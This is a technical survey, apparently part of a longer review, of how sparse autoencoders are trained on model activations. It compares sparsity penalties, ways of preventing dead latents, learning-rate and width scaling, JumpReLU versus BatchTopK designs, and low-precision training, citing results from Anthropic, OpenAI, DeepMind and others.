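| 10 | 53.8 | 215.1 | 100% | 91.12% | 3.52 |
| 11 | 59.2 | 270.1 | 100% | 93.30% | 3.57 |

L0 rises almost sixfold between layers 0 and 9, and the dead latents disappear. Bloom credits Georg Lang with the explanation that the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer. The squared error grows with the square of that norm but the L1 penalty only in proportion to it, so a fixed λ has less effect on sparsity in later layers.

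Suppose the penalty removes any feature weaker than 0.5. If a token has features of strength 0.4, 1 and 2, two remain. If a later layer has the same features at three times the strength, they become 1.2, 3 and 6, and all three remain. L0 rises from 2 to 3, although the later layer represents nothing new. The penalty is stronger relative to the features in early layers, which could also explain why up to 20% of latents died there, since Bloom's faulty ghost gradients could not revive them.

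Lang's account doesn't explain everything in the table. A weaker relative penalty should make later layers easier to reconstruct, yet variance explained falls at almost every layer, as Bloom noticed. L0 also drops after layer 9 while L1 keeps rising. Dividing L1 by L0 gives the average strength of an active latent, which stays between 2.4 and 2.9 from layer 1 to layer 9 and then jumps to 4.0 and 4.6. So up to layer 9, L1 grows because more latents fire, not because they fire more strongly. That could happen under Lang's account if the additional latents are weak, but it could also happen if later layers use more features per token, which Bloom thought reasonable too.

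Bloom did not vary λ, so the table can't separate the two explanations. He expected to retune the learning rate, λ and the number of tokens for another model or another part of the same model, but he would have kept the architecture, except perhaps the width.

### The same coefficient on rescaled data

Rescaling removes the cause that Lang identified. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe gives the activations an average length of √n, where n is the number of entries, so that λ would "mean the same thing" for transformers of different sizes. The post includes nine runs on small models, all with 131,072 latents, 200,000 steps and batches of 4,096:

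| Model and site | λ | L0 | L1 | Normalized error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, MLP | 2 | 99.6 | 17.2 | 3.1% | 98.3% |
| One layer, MLP | 5 | 38.7 | 11.6 | 6.6% | 96.4% |
| One layer, MLP | 10 | 20.1 | 7.1 | 13.1% | 91.4% |
| Four layers, MLP | 2 | 264.0 | 95.0 | 6.8% | 96.8% |
| Four layers, MLP | 5 | 69.9 | 56.9 | 12.5% | 92.9% |
| Four layers, MLP | 10 | 26.5 | 39.4 | 18.5% | 88.4% |
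| Four layers, residual stream | 2 | 81.6 | 30.4 | 9.5% | 95.7% |
| Four layers, residual stream | 5 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 16.3% | 90.4% |
| Four layers, residual stream | 10 | 8.7 | 12.5 | 25.5% | 83.9% |

At λ = 5, L0 is 39 in the one-layer MLP, 70 in the four-layer MLP and 33 in the residual stream. Interpolating between the rows suggests that an L0 of 39 would take a λ of about 7.6 in the four-layer MLP and 4.3 in the residual stream. A λ from one site is therefore only a reasonable starting point at another. Doubling λ from 5 to 10 also affects the sites differently, cutting L0 by 48% in the one-layer MLP, 62% in the four-layer MLP and 74% in the residual stream.

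No conversion of λ could remove these differences, because some activations take more latents to describe than others. The one-layer MLP reaches an error of 13.1% with 20 active latents, while the four-layer MLP needs 70 to reach 12.5%. Rescaling by one constant changes the length of the activation vectors, but not how many features a typical token contains or how their strengths are distributed.

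The choice of √n also means that the same λ lets through relatively weaker features in a wider transformer. With λ = 5, the penalty removes features weaker than 2.5, which is 11% of the average activation length when n is 512 but only 3.9% when n is 4,096. Allowing weaker features makes sense if wider transformers spread each activation over more features, but Anthropic published no test of that assumption, and the post doesn't give n for the nine runs.

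### Rules for learning rate, width and run length

The same Anthropic update contains a study by Jack Lindsey and four colleagues on how to divide a compute budget. The compute needed to train an SAE is proportional to the number of latents times the number of steps, so at a fixed budget, doubling the width means halving the number of steps. The team trained many SAEs on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer, varying both numbers to find the combination with the lowest loss at each budget. A trainer can then extrapolate the trend from small runs to choose the settings for a large one. Anthropic set its learning rates and run lengths this way, so the defaults in its April recipe are only starting points.

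Lindsey and his colleagues expected the details to change with the model, layer and optimizer. They held the learning rate and batch size fixed, and acknowledged that tuning the learning rate together with width and run length might alter the trends. Their method can't be used to choose the L1 coefficient, λ, because it ranks runs by training loss (squared error plus 5 times L1), and losses computed with different coefficients are not comparable. They chose λ by how useful the resulting latents were.

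Even at a fixed λ, runs with similar losses can differ in important ways. Two of the April runs had the same cost and almost the same loss, but their L0 differed by 30%.

Gao and colleagues report that, for TopK SAEs, the largest learning rate at which training still converges is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of latents. Increasing the number of latents from 16,384 to 16.8 million, a factor of 1,024, would mean dividing the rate by 32. They found the best rates in small sweeps and extrapolated them to their large runs.

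The best learning rate was also about four times smaller for SAEs trained to convergence than for those trained to reach the lowest error on a limited compute budget. A published learning rate is therefore hard to reuse without knowing which kind of run it came from. Gradient clipping and batch size had a substantial effect on the budget-limited runs but little on the converged ones.

The number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as SAE width to the power of 0.6 on GPT-2 small and 0.65 on GPT-4. For an SAE 1,024 times wider, these exponents predict 64 and 91 times as many tokens. Gao and colleagues warn that the individual fits are noisy, especially for GPT-4, because the sweeps were coarse. They also point out that the trend has to break eventually. At an exponent of 0.6, an SAE 16 times wider needs only 5.3 times as many tokens, so with k unchanged the average latent fires a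 third as many times during training. At large enough widths, each latent would have almost nothing to learn from. The team could not test the trend on their 16-million-latent SAE because they lacked the compute to train it to convergence.

Another formula, fitted to converged SAEs on GPT-4, relates error to both width and k. By its published coefficients, an SAE with 131,072 latents and k = 64 has the same error as one about four times wider with k = 32. The formula holds only while k is small compared with the number of entries in an activation. It also does not carry over to other language models. With k fixed at 32, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed wider SAEs to reach the same error.

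### One recipe for hundreds of autoencoders

Tuning every SAE separately becomes impractical when a project covers every layer and site. He et al. trained their 256 SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B with one learning rate, 0.0008, and one sparsity, k = 50. They rescaled the inputs, intending these settings to work at every layer and site. The learning rate rose from zero over the first 10,000 steps and fell back to zero over the last 20% of the run.

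Two further settings adapt to the SAE. The decoder vectors start at length √(2n/m) for m latents, which is 0.5 for the 32,768-latent SAEs and 0.25 for the 131,072-latent ones. By the earlier estimate for ReLU SAEs, the first reconstruction roughly matches the input at this length, so the formula replaces the hand-picked value in Anthropic's recipe. The number of active latents, k, starts at 4,096, one for each entry of the activation, and falls to 50 over the first 10% of training. When k was 50 from the start, some latents did not fire until halfway through the run.

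He et al. state that learning-rate decay helped significantly and that gradually reducing k improved convergence, but they give no figures for either. Their use of one learning rate for both SAE widths is consistent with the square-root rule, which gives only the largest rate that works. Under that rule, the limit for the wider SAEs is half that for the narrower ones, so a rate that is safe for both may train the narrower ones more slowly than necessary.

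The team used no auxiliary loss, because dead latents were "rarely an issue", and accepted about 10% inactive latents. It counted latents as inactive if they did not fire in 100,000 tokens, whereas the usual window is 10 million. A working latent that fires on one token in 100,000 on average has a 37% chance of being counted as inactive, so the share of dead latents by the usual definition must be lower.

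Lieberum and colleagues faced the same problem when training SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and 9B for Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*, with widths from about 16,000 latents to 1 million. Rescaling the activations let them keep the JumpReLU bandwidth from earlier work. But getting a particular L0 from a JumpReLU SAE still requires searching for the right λ at each site.

Fixing k avoids that search, but k still has to be chosen. Bloom's L0 ranged from 12 to 71 within one model, and a uniform 50 may be too many latents for one layer and too few for another. Reconstruction error is a poor way to choose. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows on toy data that when L0 is too low, an SAE with the correct latents reconstructs worse than one that mixes correlated features. The paper proposes detecting when L0 is too low by measuring how strongly activations project onto the decoder vectors. On Gemma-2-2B, the L0 selected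 this way matched the best performance on tests that look for known concepts in a few latents.

### Dead latents on other models

Dead-latent rates vary even more than L0. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) trained standard SAEs with 16,384 latents on 50 million tokens without an auxiliary loss. On Qwen3-8B, 61% of latents were dead at layer 9, 83% at layer 18 and 78% at layer 27. On Gemma-2-2B, the share ranged from 54% to 69% across three layers. The main Qwen3-8B runs, which used the auxiliary loss and SAEs four times wider, kept at least 99% of latents alive. Without the auxiliary loss, replacing the standard encoder with one that scores latents by cosine similarity cut the share of dead latents to 0.1% or less on Gemma, but left 72% dead at layer 18 of Qwen.

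Some apparent differences between models come from the SAE settings. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained SAEs on the output vectors of two text-embedding models, with 3,072 latents for BGE and 9,216 for Gemini. At k = 64, 5.5% of the BGE latents and 29.4% of the Gemini latents were dead. But 64 active latents are 2.1% of the BGE SAE and only 0.7% of the Gemini SAE. The share of dead Gemini latents fell to 14.1% at k = 128 and 4.1% at k = 256. Interpolating to k = 192, which would activate 2.1% of the Gemini latents, gives about 7% dead, close to the BGE result. Adding an auxiliary loss at k = 64 reduced the Gemini figure to 0.4%.

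The share of latents that die can depend as much on the SAE's width as on the model. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead latents in GPT-2 small SAEs that had 2 million latents and no measures to prevent this, while at most 20% died in Bloom's much narrower SAEs for the same model.

### Where over 70% die despite AuxK

An auxiliary loss removed most dead latents in all these language and embedding models where researchers tried it. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) reports that over 70% of latents can die on some models even with AuxK. The team trained TopK SAEs of identical design on language, vision, protein and genomic models. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72% did on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. AuxK could not bring the worst cases below 75%, but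 none of those was a language model. The team could train an SAE without dead latents for every language model in the study.

The proposed cause is that, in the affected layers, a few activation entries are large and nearly constant on every input. For example, one entry might always be about 1,000 while the others vary around zero by about 1. An encoder weight of 0.01 on that entry adds about 10 to a latent's pre-activation, so the latent fires on every input, while a weight of −0.01 subtracts about 10, so it never fires.

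In general, with the biases at zero, a latent's pre-activation splits into two parts:

w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

where w is its encoder row and μ the mean activation. The first part is the same for every input, and only the second responds to content. Simon and colleagues measure the imbalance with γ, the length of the mean divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For random encoder rows, the share of latents whose pre-activation stays negative on all of 100,000 inputs is approximately

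Φ(−4.26 / γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is practically zero at γ = 1, about 20% at γ = 5 and 39% at γ = 15, roughly the value for AlphaFold3. It can't exceed 50%, because half of all random rows point towards the mean. TopK kills many of the others, since the latents best aligned with the mean win on every input. With 8,192 latents and k = 64, the corresponding formula puts 98% of latents out of use at γ = 15 before training starts.

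Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between γ and the initial death rate was 0.82 for latents that the ReLU silences and 0.89 for those that TopK does not select. Raising γ in synthetic data raised the death rate every time, which is evidence that the relationship is causal. Death rates depend on the layer as much as on the model. In ESM3, a protein model, over 80% of latents died in early layers and under 20% in later ones with the same settings.

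### Why training and AuxK don't repair it

A latent that TopK doesn't select can recover once the selected latents weaken, and in synthetic runs at γ = 20 most did so within 200,000 steps. A latent silenced by the ReLU, meaning its pre-activation is negative on every input, can recover only if the shared bias, which the encoder subtracts, learns the mean. This is slow when the mean is large. At a learning rate of 0.0005, Adam needs about 2 million steps to bring an entry of the bias to 1,000. In synthetic runs with γ of 30 or more, the bias had moved only 50% to 70% of the way to the mean after 2 million steps, and 75% to 90% of latents were still dead. With the bias frozen, the latents silenced by the ReLU never recovered.

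AuxK doesn't help these latents either, because the team's version applies a ReLU to the dead latents before using them to fit the error, so a latent with a negative pre-activation gets no gradient. It mainly keeps more latents from dropping below zero while the dominant latents weaken. That is enough at moderate γ, but not when the mean has made most latents inactive from the start.

Centring the activations by starting the SAE's bias at their mean reduces the number of dead latents. Starting it at the geometric median worked better on certain models. Without any auxiliary loss, centring cut the share of latents dead at initialization from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3 and from 83% to almost none on ESM3. By the end of training at ESM3's layer 24, about 75% of latents were dead with the standard start, 25% with AuxK and almost none with centring. A centred SAE also captured more known biological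 concepts with fewer latents, finding 100 of 187 with 2,048 latents, while an uncentred one found 73 with 8,192.

Anthropic's 2023 recipe already used this initialization, and Gao and colleagues copied it. The April 2024 recipe dropped both the initialization and the subtraction. Without a shared bias to shift its input, a latent that starts with a negative pre-activation on every input cannot recover. Early experiments would hardly have revealed this problem, because GPT-2 and Pythia have a low γ and centring made little difference on them.

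Centring also makes the learning rate easier to carry over. In Simon and colleagues' sweeps, centring the data kept the share of dead features low across learning rates, whereas it had otherwise varied widely. Normalizing each input and scaling it to length √n instead of centring cut the share of dead features on ESM3 to about 20%, but the SAE then captured fewer biological concepts than one trained on unprocessed inputs.

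Evo1, a genomic model, was the only exception at the middle layers the team tested. After centring, 73% of its SAE latents were dead at initialization and about 58% were dead after training. In Evo1, 4 of 4,096 directions hold 99% of the variance in the activations, so latents that point in other directions never rank in the top k and never activate. Whitening the activations eliminated the dead latents. A trainer can measure both γ and this concentration of variance on a small sample before training. The analysis covers only TopK SAEs on the residual stream, and a high learning rate or a strong sparsity penalty can still kill latents that are active at initialization.

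### A weather model and a neutrino model

MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained SAEs on GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, with 2,048 to 16,384 latents and k from 16 to 256. They kept the learning rate at 0.0003 throughout and took the AuxK coefficient of 1/32 from Gao and colleagues. Sparser SAEs took much longer to bring their dead latents into use, and some never finished doing so.

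They suggest that other auxiliary settings might help, but another possible cause is an error in their printed formula, which adds the decoder bias to the dead latents' output. Some early implementations of ghost gradients contained the same mistake. If the code follows the formula, the dead latents were partly learning to cancel the bias.

Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, did not have this problem with PolarBERT, a model trained on data from the IceCube neutrino detector. Their SAE has 1,024 latents for 256-dimensional activations, with an average of 16 latents active per event. Without AuxK, 286 latents died in the full-scale run. Every nonzero auxiliary coefficient tested eliminated dead latents with little change to the reconstruction, and SAEs trained from four random seeds had no dead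 latents. Their auxiliary formula leaves out the decoder bias and treats the remaining error as a fixed target.

The team also subtracted the mean activation and divided by the standard deviation before training. A large mean therefore can't have caused the 286 latents to die, which left only the kinds of dead latent that AuxK can revive. This fits Simon and colleagues' explanation of when AuxK works, but Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues did not test it by training an SAE on uncentred activations.

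## 2025 and 2026: a recipe without code, its reproduction and current practice

In January 2025, Tom Conerly and five colleagues at Anthropic published a training recipe. It uses DeepMind's JumpReLU design, in which each latent has its own threshold, but changes the sparsity penalty, the gradients and the starting values. The team gave formulas and default settings but no code, and wrote that they had not "extensively ablated all the decisions".

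### The January 2025 recipe

Call a latent's pre-activation z, its threshold θ, its activation f and its decoder vector d. With Anthropic's settings, training lowers the average of

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ tanh(4 f_i ‖d_i‖) + 0.000003 × Σ ReLU(θ_i − z_i) ‖d_i‖

The second term is the sparsity penalty, and the third, the "pre-act loss", keeps latents from dying.

| Choice | April 2024 | January 2025 |
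|---|---|---|
| Activation function | ReLU | JumpReLU |
| Penalty on each latent | Activation times decoder length | tanh of four times that product |
| Rise of λ from zero | First 5% of steps | Whole run |
| Start of the encoder | Transpose of the decoder | The same, multiplied by n/m |
| Start of the encoder biases | Zero | Set so that about 10,000 latents fire per input |
| Dead latents | Left alone | Pre-act loss |
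| Default learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.0002 |
| Batch size | 2,048 or 4,096 | 32,768 |

The scaling of the data, the gradient clipping and the learning-rate decay over the last 20% of steps stayed the same.

**The penalty.** The penalty on each latent is λ times a tanh term that depends on the length of the vector the latent adds to the reconstruction. This term is 0.38 for a length of 0.1, 0.96 for 0.5 and 0.999 for 1, so the penalty is nearly the same for all but the weakest active latents. The total is therefore close to λ times the number of active latents, and it causes almost no shrinkage. An isolated feature of strength 6 would be reconstructed at 3.5 under the L1 penalty at the April default, but at almost exactly 6 here. However, activating a latent lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than about λ, which at λ = 20 requires a strength of about 4.5.

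The January post doesn't mention Anthropic's February 2024 finding that a tanh penalty made latents much harder to interpret, and it reports no test of interpretability.

Like DeepMind, Anthropic trains the threshold using pre-activations that fall in a window around it. Anthropic starts the threshold at 0.1 and makes the window 2 wide. For activations with 4,096 entries, that is about 30 times the width of DeepMind's window after conversion to the same scale. The wider window makes the gradient estimate less noisy but more biased. It also initially reaches down to −0.9, so it includes negative pre-activations. DeepMind had excluded these because they distort the gradient, but Anthropic's formulas include no such step.

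With the encoder biases at zero, almost no latent would fire in an SAE with 131,072 latents and activations of 4,096 entries. The published formulas would give its decoder vectors a starting length of about 0.58 and its encoder rows a starting length of about 0.018. For a rescaled input, a typical pre-activation would also be about 0.018, far below the threshold of 0.1.

Anthropic therefore runs a sample of the data through the encoder and sets each bias so that its latent fires on a fraction 10,000/m of inputs. In this example the fraction is 7.6%, which requires a bias of about 0.074 if the pre-activations are normally distributed. Every latent then receives gradients from the start of training, and almost every pre-activation falls inside the window.

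The team thinks this step is important for avoiding dead latents, but much of the need for it comes from the small encoder weights. If the encoder started as an unscaled copy of the decoder, with biases at zero, about 43% of latents would fire. The rule also can't apply to an SAE with fewer than 10,000 latents.

The pre-act loss pushes a latent's pre-activation up towards the threshold on every token where the latent doesn't fire. Each push is tiny, but a rare latent receives one on almost every token. If a latent fires on one token in 100,000, these pushes together balance an average downward push of 0.3 on each token where it fires. If it fires on one token in 1,000, they balance only 0.003, so the loss hardly affects common latents.

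The pre-act loss gives a dead latent its only gradient, and Adam compensates for that gradient's small size. At the default learning rate, the encoder bias alone would rise by 1 over about 5,000 steps. The loss only makes the latent fire again and, unlike AuxK, doesn't steer it towards anything the SAE reconstructs badly. Once the latent fires, the reconstruction error has to give it a useful direction. Anthropic reports that the term was "extremely helpful" against dead latents but gives no figures.

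**The rise of λ.** As λ rises, the SAE goes from thousands of active latents to fewer and fewer, until the last step. *Sparse but Wrong* offers some independent support for starting dense, from a toy model with 50 known features, 11 active on average. SAEs whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 learned the correct features, while those whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 still had many incorrect ones at the end. These SAEs followed a preset L0 schedule instead of using a penalty, so the test supports the general approach but not Anthropic's particular schedule.

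### Errors and ambiguities in the formulas

Anthropic later corrected the formula for the decoder's initial entries. The first version drew them from between −1/n and 1/n instead of between −1/√n and 1/√n. For activations with n = 4,096 entries, the mistake makes every initial decoder entry 64 times too small. A single Adam step of 0.0002 would then move a typical entry by more than its own size, so the starting directions would disappear almost immediately. The correction note is undated and doesn't describe how the error affected training.

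Other problems remain in the corrected version:

- Anthropic uses values of λ "around 10" in one paragraph and recommends a default of 20 in another.
- The formulas define t as the logarithm of the threshold, but the settings start t at 0.1. Read literally, this gives a threshold of 1.1, and the first reconstruction in the example above would be about three times as long as the input. A threshold of 0.1 gives about 0.3 times, so 0.1 is probably the threshold itself.
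- The printed pre-act loss contains the activation f where the formula above has the pre-activation z. A silent latent's activation is always zero, so the printed version would send no gradient to its encoder. It would lower the threshold, but that can't revive a latent whose pre-activation is always negative. *Sparse but Wrong* uses the pre-activation, which also fits the name of the term.
- Anthropic writes that the artificial gradient reaches all parameters, whereas DeepMind applied it only to thresholds. In the printed derivatives, however, only the threshold learns from the window. The sentence may refer to the tanh penalty, which trains the encoder and decoder of latents that fire, or the formulas may lack a term.

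The last ambiguity could affect results, because DeepMind's researchers had found that using artificial gradients for all the parameters worked less well than using them only for the thresholds.

### BatchTopK, the easier alternative

By 2025, many people training SAEs had chosen BatchTopK over JumpReLU. Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda introduced BatchTopK in 2024. It keeps the b × k largest pre-activations across a batch of b tokens, rather than the k largest on each token, so some tokens can use more latents than others.

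For example, take k = 2 and two tokens, one with pre-activations 5, 4 and 3 and the other with 2, 0.5 and 0.4. TopK keeps 5 and 4 from the first token and 2 and 0.5 from the second. BatchTopK keeps 5, 4, 3 and 2, so three latents fire on the first token and one on the second.

The trainer still chooses the average L0 directly. But the latents kept for a token depend on the rest of its batch, which is inconvenient after training. Trainers therefore estimate a single threshold during training, usually as a moving average of the smallest activation kept, and then apply it to every token. The finished SAE is a JumpReLU SAE whose latents all share that threshold.

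The main theoretical argument for JumpReLU is that weak and strong concepts may need different thresholds, which a JumpReLU SAE can learn, while a BatchTopK SAE applies the same threshold to every feature.

### The reproduction in SAELens

David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso needed JumpReLU SAEs to compare with BatchTopK in *Sparse but Wrong*. SAELens and another open library already included DeepMind's method for training them, but it was hard to use. L0 hardly fell for much of a run, and raising the sparsity coefficient seemed to have no effect until after about a billion tokens, so a user could easily conclude that training had failed and stop too early. The method had also never worked for them on toy models. In the SAELens guide, Decode Research still recommends training for 2 billion tokens or more with this method.

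The narrow window is a plausible cause, because the fewer tokens fall inside it, the more slowly λ can affect sparsity.

The two researchers then tried Anthropic's recipe. They thought the field had largely ignored it because it came without sample code, benchmarks or a theoretical justification. It behaved much like an ordinary L1 SAE. Changing λ changed L0, training needed fewer tokens, and the recipe worked on toy models. They added it to SAELens in 2025.

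In the toy model with 11 active features on average, a wide range of λ values gave an L0 close to 11. L1 SAEs reach the correct L0 more consistently on such data. The researchers also measured the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder vectors, which was lowest near the correct L0. A low value is a good sign because latents that mix several features tend to resemble each other.

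They then trained JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs on 1 billion tokens at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. They scored the SAEs by sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier can detect a known concept from a few latents. The two designs performed similarly at low L0, but JumpReLU did much better at high L0. They suspect that JumpReLU's separate thresholds kept each latent close to the right cut-off even when the overall L0 was too high.

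This is good evidence that the recipe works outside Anthropic. It doesn't show which part makes it work, because the paper reports no runs without the tanh penalty, the wide window or the pre-act loss. The researchers also didn't publish a direct comparison with DeepMind's method, so the claim that the new one is easier to train rests on their experience.

The reproduction wasn't exact either. The toy runs used a constant learning rate and had too few latents to follow the 10,000-latent rule. Decode Research's example of Anthropic's settings leaves out that rule too. The paper also gives two batch sizes for its toy experiments, 500 in the main text and 1,024 in an appendix.

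### Designs in use in 2026

As of April 2026, the SAELens guide labels BatchTopK, its Matryoshka variant and JumpReLU as state of the art, and TopK, Gated and L1 SAEs as legacy designs. OpenMOSS, which maintains another open library, calls JumpReLU and BatchTopK common modern choices. But the research group EleutherAI built its library around ordinary TopK. EleutherAI's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* describes TopK as better than L1 on both sparsity and reconstruction, and the group doesn't plan to support L1.

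Work published in 2026 varies more than the labels suggest. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, written by chanind-goodfire for the interpretability company Goodfire, tests ways to save memory, mainly with BatchTopK. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses DeepMind's JumpReLU method to train SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) uses TopK with decoder vectors that have only a few nonzero entries.

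| | Goodfire | Alibaba | Expander SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | BatchTopK, k = 100 | JumpReLU, count penalty | TopK, usually k = 64 |
| Dead latents | Auxiliary loss | None in the training details | Resampling |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0002 | 0.0003 |
| Schedule | Decay over the last 20% | Warmup over 1,000 steps | Cosine decay |
| Adam's beta1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Batch size | 4,096 | 20,480 | 256 |

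Alibaba's team used the same settings for every SAE, including DeepMind's bandwidth of 0.001 and beta1 of zero. It set λ to 1 "with a target L0" of 80 or 160, but the printed loss has no target term, so readers can't reproduce that part from the formula. The training text came from a set of about 9 billion tokens, which is enough for a method that needs at least 2 billion.

### Treating dead latents

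BatchTopK users generally pair it with OpenAI's AuxK loss or a close variant. *Sparse but Wrong* does this, as does chanind-goodfire, with a coefficient of 1 instead of OpenAI's 1/32. OpenAI found that the coefficient made little difference, but it tested a different design and presumably a smaller range of coefficients. The evidence for AuxK comes mostly from OpenAI's earlier tests, since neither of the two newer works compares runs with and without it.

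Resampling is also still in use. Mendoza-Smith checks for dead latents every 1,000 steps of a 5,000-step run and counts a latent as dead if it fired on fewer than 5 of the last 256,000 activations. The procedure points each dead latent at the input in the current batch with the largest error, and turns off if more than 80% of latents are dead.

Bricken and colleagues had instead drawn a separate random input for each dead latent, so that the latents would not all learn the same thing. Mendoza-Smith's sparse decoder vectors avoid that problem because each latent can copy only its own few entries of the error. But the paper also applies the rule to an ordinary dense SAE as a baseline, where, as written, it would give every latent revived in the same round an identical direction. At most 0.7% of latents were dead in the main comparison of dense and Expander SAEs, but those runs had only 4,096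 latents, and the paper doesn't test resampling separately.

Another approach is to start TopK training with a large k and then reduce it. EleutherAI offers a linear schedule for this but lists it as experimental. He, Shu and colleagues had used a similar schedule for *Llama Scope*, and the toy results also favor starting dense. None of this work measures how much the schedule reduces dead latents at a realistic width.

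The evidence for replacing Adam is weaker. EleutherAI researchers reported online that two other optimizers, Muon and Signum, had fixed dead latents and seemed to cut training time by about half. Signum moves every weight by the same amount and uses recent gradients only to decide whether to increase or decrease it. Muon evens out the update to each weight matrix so that a few strong directions don't dominate it. The researchers gave no dead-latent rates for a matched comparison with Adam. In one experiment with several stacked TopK layers, the number of dead latents still grew with each layer under Muon, until a lower learning rate reduced the share to about 3%.

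Another researcher in the same discussion nearly eliminated dead latents by adding a small penalty on how much the latents' average pre-activations differ. The result fits Simon and colleagues' account of how a large mean activation kills latents, but it is one informal report without published figures.

OpenMOSS recommends trying several scales for the starting encoder and decoder weights and keeping the one with the lowest initial error. This method uses the actual data to set the weights' length instead of picking it by hand, but a low initial error doesn't guarantee a better SAE after training.

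### Low-precision training

The Goodfire experiments are the most systematic test of a training choice in this period. They tested how many bits an SAE needs for its weights, its calculations and Adam's running averages. Using fewer bits saves memory, which makes wider SAEs possible. At 262,144 latents, 16-bit weights with 8-bit running averages took 22 GiB of memory instead of 50, and each step was about 1.4 times as fast.

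The main comparison covers eleven combinations on one layer of Gemma-2-2b and one of Qwen2.5-3B, with 32,768 latents and 500 million tokens per run. On 113 probing tasks, 8-bit running averages made no detectable difference. But the SAEs had never seen the first position of a text during training, where activations are far larger than usual. On those tokens in Gemma, the error relative to full precision was:

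| Weights | Adam's running averages | Relative error | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 32-bit | 0.99 | 1 |
| 16-bit | 16-bit | 1.22 | 1 |
| 16-bit | 8-bit, with stochastic rounding | 2.10 | 3 |
| 16-bit | 8-bit | 23.5 | 3 |

Stochastic rounding turns 10.3 into 10 with 70% probability and into 11 with 30% probability. Ordinary rounding would always give 10, so a long series of small changes could all be lost. Stochastic rounding preserves them on average, but adds about 1.6% to the time per step in a million-latent run.

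Anthropic's JumpReLU recipe was sensitive to numerical precision. With the same data and the same λ, the SAE ended at an L0 of 17 in full precision, 70 with 8-bit running averages and 86 after adding stochastic rounding. The 8-bit format rounded away most of the updates to the thresholds, so they could not rise enough. This problem was not visible in the training loss. Keeping full precision for the thresholds alone largely fixed it, though the evidence is one shorter run.

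Anthropic's recommended default λ of 20 can also transfer poorly. In the full-precision test, λ was 0.625, 1/32 of the default, yet L0 still fell to 17 when the target was 100.

Decode Research warns that SAEs often train badly when the user sets SAELens to bfloat16, a 16-bit format, but Decode Research doesn't know why. A difference in learning rate may explain why the Goodfire result seems to contradict this warning. For a weight near 0.05, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00024 apart. An update of 0.0003, the rate in the Goodfire runs, moves the weight to the next number. An update of 0.00005, the rate in the guide's L1 example, is less than half the gap, so it is lost to rounding unless the trainer keeps a more precise copy of the weights.

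### Settings that spread by copying

The SAELens guide encourages newcomers to copy the configuration of a released SAE as a starting point. This saves time but also preserves settings that nobody has tested.

In *Training SAEs*, a set of practical notes last updated in November 2025, Stevens says which advice he has tried. He keeps the unit-length decoder vectors and gradient projection from Anthropic's 2023 recipe, and clips gradients at Anthropic's value of 1. He uses Adam because "basically everyone" does, and finds no consensus on its beta settings. He replaces Anthropic's bias initialization with a standard random one and has not used any auxiliary loss.

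Stevens also recommends initializing each encoder row as a blend of a random vector and a random data point with the mean subtracted, so that latents begin where the data lie. He reports that this works empirically but gives no measurements. He notes that Anthropic suggests a blend with 80% data for SAEs but 40% for a related kind of network.

Stevens scales activations to an average length of √n so that the same k will "mean the same thing" for different models. Anthropic had given that reason for λ, whose effect does depend on scale. The reason doesn't apply to k, which is a count of latents, because multiplying all the activations and biases by a constant doesn't change which latents are the k largest. Scaling may still make it easier to reuse a learning rate in a TopK SAE.

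## Whether training choices change the features found

Most of the training choices described so far lower the loss, save compute or keep more latents alive. Views differ on whether they also help determine which latents appear. If they do, a claim about what a language model represents may depend on how someone trained the SAE. Two SAEs can have equally interpretable latents without having the same ones, so some conclusions about a model may hold for any reasonably trained SAE while others may not.

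### Results that survived a change of recipe

Nanda reproduced Anthropic's core 2023 results despite cruder resampling and a bug in his decoder constraint. In a later blind comparison at Anthropic, raters found no discernible difference in interpretability between Gated, TopK and standard SAEs. Both results concern how interpretable a typical latent is, not whether different training recipes find the same concepts.

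Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) came closer to checking this in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated 382,459 sentences with labels for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They trained several types of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. With every type, a simple classifier could recover the concepts almost perfectly from the latents, and most latents were sensitive to only one concept. SAEs trained on these sentences did about as well as released SAEs trained on much larger amounts of natural text.

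The type of SAE affected how well a single latent matched a concept, and TopK was among the better types. But every type spread concepts over several latents, and a classifier generally kept improving until it used about ten of them. A researcher who looks only at the best-matching latent may therefore describe the same concept differently depending on the SAE. Results for four common concepts are also weak evidence about rare ones, which an SAE is more likely to miss.

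### The tanh penalty

In February 2024, Anthropic reported a change that improved the usual scores but made the latents worse. To remove shrinkage, the team replaced the L1 penalty on each activation x with

(A/B) tanh(Bx)

Near zero, this penalty behaves like an L1 penalty with coefficient A, but for large activations it levels off at A/B. With A = 1 and B = 4, an activation of 0.1 adds 0.095 to the loss, almost the same as under L1. An activation of 2 adds only 0.25 instead of 2, and there is almost no pressure to shrink it.

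The new SAEs had a better trade-off between L0 and loss recovered, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret. The team traced this to a larger number of latents that fired very often, some on over 10% of tokens. Varying A and B over a wide range didn't fix the problem, and neither did small changes to the architecture.

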